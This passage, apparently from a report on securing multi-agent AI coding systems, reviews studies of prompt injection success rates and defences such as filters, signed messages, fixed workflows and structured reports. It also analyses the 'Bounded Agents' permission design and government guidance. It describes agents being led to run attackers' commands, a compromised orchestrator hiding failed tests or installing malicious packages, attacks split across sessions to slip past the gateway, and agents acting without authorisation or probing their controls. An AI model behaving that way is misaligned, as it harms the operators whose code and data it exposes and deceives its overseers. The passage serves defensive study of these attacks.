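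### Filters and signed messages

A filter removes or blocks anything that resembles an instruction before an agent reads the text. ServiceNow's protection failed in Costello's tests, but a few successful attacks do not show how many others it would have stopped.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents. At first, 31.2% of attempts succeeded. Attacks through tool results, which include web pages and documents, had the highest success rate at 43%. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Attempts to corrupt the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time, but each success did the most damage because it affected the whole system.

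Four defences together reduced the overall rate to 4.2%. Cleaning text entering or leaving an agent cut injection through tool results by 78%, which would leave a rate of about 9%. Signing messages and recording where their content came from cut injection between agents by 91%, to about 3%. The record of origin is more useful than the signature against a deceived worker, because that worker's signature is valid. A monitor for unusual communication caught 84% of the attempts to work through the orchestrator. Giving each role access only to its own tools eliminated the attacks in which one agent gained another's powers. This result supports the kind of limit on delegated authority that *Bounded Agents* proposes.

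The same tests are evidence against relying on system prompts. The prompts set limits on each agent's role, but four of the six agents exceeded those limits in at least one test.

A success rate of 4.2% is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 58% chance of at least one success. A stranger can file 20 issues on a public repository in an afternoon. The real figure could be lower, because a filter that detects a text once will probably detect it again. It could also be higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

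*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports mixed results from a small experiment in October 2026. Most attempts to make agents in a group chat reveal a secret failed, and when one agent did reveal it, the two others did not repeat it. This is evidence against the idea that one injected agent always infects the rest. In another test, a lead agent coordinated several subagents, and a particular request failed all five times. When the researchers repeated the request up to 15 times in a conversation, it succeeded in three out of five trials. Five trials are too few for a reliable rate, but an operator should at least count repeated refusals and treat them as a warning.

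OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without any injection, so the limits on what agents may do cannot depend on detecting one.

### Stronger models

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models will solve the problem, partly because a more capable model is also better at carrying out a complicated attack.

Triedman and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the orchestrator in CrewAI, keeping the workers' model the same. The attack succeeded more often with GPT-4o in seven of eight comparisons. They suggest that this was because GPT-4o completed the steps more reliably. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a different way to manage agents' memory, states more generally that making a model better at following instructions also makes it more likely to follow an attacker's.

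The newer results are more encouraging. In the study by Mao and colleagues, under OpenCode, the stronger model in each of the four families caused less final harm than the cheaper one.

| Model family | Harm score with the stronger orchestrator | Harm score with the cheaper orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.5 (Sol) | 27.6 (Luna) |
| Kimi | 12.6 (K3) | 13.6 (K2.6) |
| GLM | 17.9 (5.2) | 34.3 (4.7) |
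| Minimax | 17.6 (M3) | 31.3 (M2.5) |

For GLM and Minimax, the stronger model roughly halved the harm score, so saving money by using a weaker orchestrator may not be worth it. But no model's score was close to zero. Kimi-K3 had the lowest score, yet it still followed the risky agent in 92% of the cases where another agent contradicted it, so its low score may be partly due to luck or to the particular tasks.

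The arrangement of the agents may matter more than the choice of model, according to *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (August 2026), which tested four kinds of attack on three models. It reports that success rates differed by at most seven percentage points between models and by about 25 between kinds of attack. The details are unreliable, because the range it gives for one attack, 61 to 72%, is wider than seven points. Still, every kind of attack succeeded more than 60% of the time, so none of the three models offered much protection.

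A stronger model is probably worth using as the orchestrator, but the operator cannot calculate how much safety it adds. A new version may also behave differently, so the operator would have to repeat the tests after each model change.

Some evidence supports mixing models as a cheaper measure. Mao and his colleagues found that the risky answer remained the preferred one in 24.0% of tasks when the correction came from a subagent of the orchestrator's own model family, compared with 3.3% when it came from another family. They did not establish why. Models from one company may miss the same errors, or the tasks may have differed in other ways. The company with 20 workers could try having another company's model review important changes at little cost.

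### Fixed workflows

If an attack works by changing which agent acts next, an operator could fix the order in advance. AutoGen has a mode in which agents always take turns in the same sequence, and Triedman and his colleagues tested it.

The fixed order did not help. Averaged over the four models, the malicious web page succeeded in 77% of runs, compared with 67% and 70% for the two AutoGen orchestrators that chose the next agent freely. The malicious local file succeeded in 58% of runs with the fixed order, about as often as with the others. One reason is that the sequence included an agent that could execute code. The attacker did not have to get this agent called, because it would run anyway, and its actions still depended on the text it received.

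A workflow has to fix which actions are permitted as well as their order. The example company knows beforehand that replacing a logging library means editing certain files, running the existing tests and submitting the change for review. The control server could allow only those steps. If a worker reported that it had to run a setup program and the orchestrator accepted the report, the server would still refuse because the program is not in the workflow.

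None of the three studies measured a workflow this strict. The nearest evidence is He and Yu's gateway test, which used scripted requests instead of a real model. The disadvantage of a strict workflow is that it stops whenever something unexpected happens, and people use agents partly because they can handle surprises. It suits the company's 40 similar repositories better than an open-ended task such as finding out why a program crashes.

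A less rigid option is to require only one step, an independent check before the first action that changes anything. The timing results support this, since early corrections were far more effective than late ones. But in Mao's tests, forcing such a check had little effect on final harm. Under OpenCode, it also raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. It worked worst under OpenClaw, where it made six of the eight measures worse, apparently because the orchestrator often lacked the answers it needed to judge the risk.

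### Separating data from instructions

The worker needs to read the stranger's issue, but the orchestrator may need only a few facts from it. An operator can try to mark the stranger's text as data, or keep it from reaching the orchestrator.

Marking is the easier method. A technique called spotlighting puts markers around outside text, or encodes it, so that the model can tell material from instructions. *AgentSys* points out that such methods still depend on the model treating marked text as material. There is also little evidence on how they perform in a swarm, and *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) describes the effectiveness of existing defences in multi-agent systems as underexplored. If one agent summarises marked text and leaves out the marks, the next agent can't use them to recognise what came from outside.

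Keeping the text away from the model is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how the model responds to it. The control server could accept a worker's report only as a form with fixed fields, such as the repository number, test result and library version. A test result that can only be "passed" or "failed" has no room for an instruction. The server would have to check the form with ordinary software, because a model checking it could be steered by any instructions injected into it.

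Lupinacci and his colleagues found some evidence for this in an experiment with narrower tools. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool meant only to test the connection to a network address. When a user or a document supplied an address with a malicious command attached, all three models passed both to the tool, which ran the command. The tool's developer had not made it check that its input was only an address.

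When the same material came from another agent, none of the three models ran the command. The second agent took the address it needed and ignored the rest. This was the only arrangement in the study where the multi-agent attack failed completely, but it failed because the models extracted just the address, which they might not do every time. A tool that rejects anything except an address would have given the same protection on all three routes.

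The researchers then replaced the tool with a file-finding program that can also start other programs. All three models ran the attacker's command again, including when the request came through another agent. Both tools sounded harmless, so an operator needs to check everything the underlying program can do and remove the functions an agent does not need.

Fixed fields can also leave out information the orchestrator needs. If a worker reports only that the tests failed, the orchestrator cannot work out why, and the reason may be in the text that was left out. The company could store the worker's full explanation separately for an engineer to read, or give it to an agent that has no tools and can only choose from a fixed list. A stranger's text could still lead that agent to choose wrongly, but the worst result would be a bad choice among options the company had already decided it could accept.

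## Bounded Agents, a design for limiting what one compromised component can do

No defence against injected text works every time, so an operator also has to limit what an agent can do once an attacker controls it. *Bounded Agents*, a design proposed by the independent researcher Muruaga in August 2026, gives every task a signed record of permissions. These permissions can shrink but never grow when one agent hands work to another, and software outside the models checks each action against them.

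### Assets, attackers and trusted software

The assets listed in Bounded Agents are a company's data, tools and cloud resources, its channels to the outside (such as email), irreversible actions, and the audit log. The list omits system prompts and provider keys, which a control server also has to protect.

Muruaga assumes that an attacker can take complete control of any one agent or tool server, including the orchestrator. The attacker can also plant text in documents, learn from refused requests and keep his influence until the task ends.

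The assumption has an important exception. The attacker cannot touch the service that identifies users and agents, the policy service that decides on requests, the tool gateway that enforces the decisions, the approval service or the log. (Unlike LiteLLM, a tool gateway handles calls to tools, not to models.)

### How permissions shrink at each handover

When an engineer starts a task, the infrastructure creates a permission record. It lists the resources an agent may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the forbidden combinations of actions (X). When one agent delegates to another, the infrastructure combines the first agent's record with the one for the second agent's role:

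(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The symbol ∩ means that an action is allowed only if both records allow it, and ∪ means that an action is prohibited if either record prohibits it. Suppose an engineer at the company with 20 workers grants the right to read and edit all 40 repositories, and worker 7's role covers reading, editing and deleting two of them. Worker 7 can then read and edit those two repositories but cannot delete them, because the engineer didn't grant that right.

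The record also sets six budgets, which limit the length of the delegation chain, the total potential damage, the number of irreversible actions, the sensitivity of the data, movement between domains, and computing cost. For the damage budget, the operator scores each resource from 0 to 1 by how many people or systems it affects, how hard the harm is to reverse and how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14 and a production database 0.88. By default, each handover cuts the damage ceiling to 70% of its previous value. If the engineer starts with a ceiling of 1, the orchestrator gets 0.7 and a worker 0.49, so neither can access the production database.

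Muruaga proves that an agent can never reach more than the agent that delegated to it can, provided that damage scores stay consistent and each agent inherits the damage already counted against its delegator. But the proof doesn't guarantee that an agent will reach less. A company that gave all 20 workers a role covering all 40 repositories would satisfy the theorem without limiting which of those repositories a compromised worker could reach.

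### Six checks before every action

Every tool call passes through the tool gateway, which allows it only if it passes six checks.

| Check | When the tool gateway refuses |
|---|---|
| Identity | The caller is not a known member of the delegation chain |
| Permissions | The action exceeds the caller's permissions or budgets, or completes a forbidden combination |
| Context | The request belongs to a different task or policy version |
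| Approval | The action's risk score is above a threshold and nobody has approved that exact action |
| Evidence | The log is unreachable, so the action would leave no record |
| Purpose | The action does not fit the purpose that the user declared at the start |

The rule against combinations of actions is the most original part of the design. The gateway records which types of action have occurred in a session and blocks public comments after a confidential read, which would stop an injected worker from copying private code into a comment. The rule can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a file, copying it somewhere harmless and then sending the copy.

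Muruaga proves that this works if the list of forbidden pairs is complete and the gateway handles requests one at a time. The first action of a pair is then already in the history when an agent requests the second. The proof is simple and convincing, but its first condition is hard to meet because somebody has to think of every harmful combination in advance.

Another weakness is that the design can lift the ban on a forbidden pair of actions for a session if the user's declared purpose requires both. A company that asked its workers to read private repositories and answer public issues might therefore remove the protection where it was most needed. This exception does not apply to bans on longer sequences.

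### What the tests found

Muruaga used three public collections of attacks. For InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, he ran the checks on scripted cases without a live model. For AgentDojo, a live model, Claude Haiku 4.5, worked on office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. This imitates an attacker who fully controls the model, so the results hardly depend on how well the model resists injection.

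| Attacks | Success without the design | Success with the design |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive (200 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy (200 cases) | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75 to 100%, depending on the task | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
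| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The 0% results depend on the lists of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent list, data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. He wrote the lists for these tests and corrected faulty policies before the final runs. The results are therefore good evidence that the gateway enforces a complete list, but they do not show that an ordinary operator would write one.

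The design also depends on correct labels. Two data-exporting tools in Agent Security Bench got through because the test had classified their actions as "write" rather than "send externally". The correct label would have blocked both, as Muruaga reports, but an operator could easily mislabel one tool out of dozens in the same way.

The 60.4% is the most worrying result for a company whose agents write code. Each of these attacks needs only one action, which the agent has permission to take. For example, a worker that may edit its repository can add a malicious package to it. The design does not examine an action's details, so the gateway handles this like any other edit, and the operator needs a separate check on what the worker writes.

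In the AgentDojo tests, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was the same type as the user's task, such as creating a calendar entry. The other four used a combination missing from the list.

Muruaga also tried 24 attack variants of his own, and the gateway blocked 23. This is weaker evidence because a system's designer is unlikely to think of everything an outsider would try. Progent, an existing system for restricting agents' permissions, also reduced the attack success rate to 0% in the domains available, and agents using it completed slightly more tasks than those using the gateway.

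### When several components fail together

The one variant that got through split an attack between two sessions, one that read the data and one that sent it out. The gateway keeps a separate history for each session, so neither history contained the forbidden pair. Muruaga concedes that the design does not cover this case and leaves cross-session history to future work.

An attacker who controls agents in two sessions still needs a way to pass data between them. The example company's server provides one by storing reports that later tasks reuse.

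The combination rule still works if the attacker controls several agents in one session, because those agents share a history. If the company puts all 20 workers in one session, though, a single confidential read would stop every worker from posting publicly. Giving each worker its own session would prevent this, but compromised workers could then divide an attack between them.

The theorem about shrinking permissions still holds when several agents fail, but it limits each delegation chain separately, so twenty compromised workers with access to two repositories each can together damage all 40. None of the guarantees apply if the attacker controls the policy service or the tool gateway.

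### Twenty workers and 40 repositories

Narrow permissions could help the example company by reducing its exposure, meaning the average number of repositories per day that an attacker can reach through compromised workers. To estimate the reduction, suppose each worker has a 1% chance of being compromised on any day, an invented figure.

If all 20 workers share one credential for all 40 repositories, a single compromise exposes every repository. If each worker has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18.2%, and the expected number of exposed repositories is 18.2% of 40, or about 7.3. If each worker instead has a token for two repositories that no other worker can reach, the expected number is 20 × 1% × 2, or 0.4.

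The advantage depends on the workers being compromised independently. If one poisoned document compromises all 20 together on 1% of days, both arrangements expose all 40 repositories on those days, an average of 0.4 repositories per day. The average for the shared credential falls because compromises happen on fewer days.

| Cause of compromise | Chance of at least one per day | Exposure with a shared credential | Exposure with separate tokens |
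|---|---|---|---|
| Independent for each worker | 18% | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| Half independent, half common to all | 10% | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Common to all | 1% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last row describes a realistic danger for this company, because all 20 workers use the same model and instructions and probably read the documentation of the same logging library. Separate tokens are still worth having, because the middle row shows a tenfold reduction even when half the risk comes from a common cause.

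Limiting each token to a single task can reduce exposure in the last row too. If the server starts a fresh worker for each repository and cancels its token when the job ends, a compromise that lasts for one job exposes only one repository per worker. This halves the exposure to 0.2, even if all 20 workers fail together. The benefit disappears if the next 20 workers read the same poisoned document.

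### A compromised orchestrator

Under Muruaga's rules, no worker can have a permission that the orchestrator lacks, so an orchestrator that assigns work on 40 repositories must have permissions for all of them. If it also has a 1% daily chance of compromise, it adds an exposure of 0.4, as much as the 20 workers together.

The gateway would still stop a compromised orchestrator from going outside the engineer's original grant, completing a forbidden combination or skipping a required approval. But if the task included installing packages, the orchestrator could order every worker to install a malicious one. It could also hide failed tests from the engineer or waste the budget on useless work.

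It would be safer for the policy service to issue tokens directly to the workers, based on the engineer's request. The orchestrator could then assign repositories to workers but couldn't edit the code in them. It could still give workers bad instructions, so somebody would have to review the workers' changes before they took effect.

### A compromised control server

If the policy service, signing keys and tool gateway run on the control server, an attacker who takes it over can write themselves a permission record for all 40 repositories, approve their own requests and edit the log. A flaw like the one in Paperclip's import route would then defeat the design.

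Keeping the policy service and keys on separate machines considerably limits an attacker who compromises the control server. He can still read messages, rewrite prompts, start and stop workers, and misuse the permissions of any running task, but he cannot copy the keys or grant himself new permissions. If the log is also on a separate machine, he cannot erase his traces. If the engineers have authorised work on ten of the 40 repositories that day, he can reach only those ten.

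This design only works if the policy service independently confirms that an engineer requested each task. If it relies on the control server for this confirmation, the attacker can invent a task that covers every repository and receive a genuine permission record. The tools must also reject requests that do not come through the tool gateway. The machines need separate administrator credentials so that one stolen login does not open all of them.

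Separation also gives the operator another way to stop the agents. If the control server ignores a stop command, the policy service can refuse all further tool calls. The workers could still call models and run up charges, so the operator would also have to block the provider keys.

### Delay, approvals and blocked work

The checks are fast. In Muruaga's measurements on an idle laptop processor, 99% took about 0.24 milliseconds or less. He did not include network delays, calls to a remote policy service or log writes, all of which an operator adds by using separate machines. If each check took 5 milliseconds and the gateway handled them one at a time, the last of 20 simultaneous requests would wait a tenth of a second, which is still short compared with the time a model usually takes to answer.

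Blocked work is a more serious drawback. Across 949 pairings of a user's task with an attack, the completion rate of agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval. With simulated approvals, it fell by 8.6 points overall, dropping from 96.2% to 86.7% for office tasks but hardly changing for travel tasks. If the example company lost 8.6% of its work, an engineer would have to finish three or four of the 40 repositories by hand.

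The approvals were simulated, but real ones would take people's time. Muruaga suggests setting the risk threshold so that the approval burden stays below 15%. If this means 15% of actions, and each of the 20 workers takes 100 actions a day, people would have to decide on up to 300 requests a day. At one minute each, that would take five hours, and a tired reviewer may start approving everything.

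The operator must also keep the system available, but the gateway refuses every action when the log is unreachable. If the log worked 99.9% of the time, all 20 workers would stop for about 43 minutes a month. An attacker who could block the log could stop them at any time. These stoppages seem acceptable when the workers are replacing a logging library, since that work can wait, but they would be harder to accept for agents that respond to emergencies.

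### What official bodies ask for

Government agencies recommend much of what Muruaga proposes, but their documents differ in status.

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance by six allied agencies | Published in May 2026 as completed, non-binding advice | Permissions, identity, delegation, monitoring and human approval |
| Advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Interim advice of 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will replace | Sandboxes, credentials, separated systems and emergency stops |
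| Multi-agent controls from NIST, the US standards agency | Planned, with no draft listed by 20 October 2026 | Protecting data and users in systems with several agents |

In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and only the permissions its task requires. Credentials should expire when the task is complete, and a central policy service should check every request as it arrives. The agencies warn against checking permissions only at startup, because an attacker can exploit an old decision after circumstances have changed.

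They also recommend that agents be unable to change their own privileges, and that every delegation have an expiry time and a record of who granted what. The roles of orchestrator, reader and "actuator" (an agent that takes actions) should be separate. This is stricter than *Bounded Agents*, which requires the orchestrator to hold every permission it passes on.

The agencies warn that agents may chain actions in unexpected ways, but they do not recommend a list of forbidden combinations like Muruaga's. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest approval by several agents, which is weak protection if all the approvers have read the same poisoned document. For high-stakes actions, they also require a person's approval, and the system's designers or operators must decide when that approval is necessary.

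Their most restrictive recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the example company should probably not let 20 agents edit private code in 40 repositories, however well it limits their permissions. Many companies will ignore this advice, but it is reasonable until someone has tested designs like *Bounded Agents* in real use.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC also released a summary of the joint guidance. The NCSC's August advice followed several incidents in which AI systems acted without authorisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC warns operators not to rely only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. It wants them to block network connections by default where possible, and to include API keys,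 remote-login keys and open sessions when they estimate how much damage an agent could do.

The NCSC also recommends separating the agents from their supporting infrastructure and from the services that run the models, because agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. This supports keeping the policy service on its own machine. Operators should be able to halt agents immediately, if necessary by cutting their access to the network and the model. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* adds that an agent that contacts other organisations' systems should let those organisations easily identify who is responsible for it.

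NIST's work is much less advanced. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a project to adapt the agency's general catalogue of security controls to AI. In October 2026, NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name to comply with an executive order. One of the five planned sets of controls is for multi-agent systems, but so far NIST lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and a discussion draft on predictive AI from January 2026.
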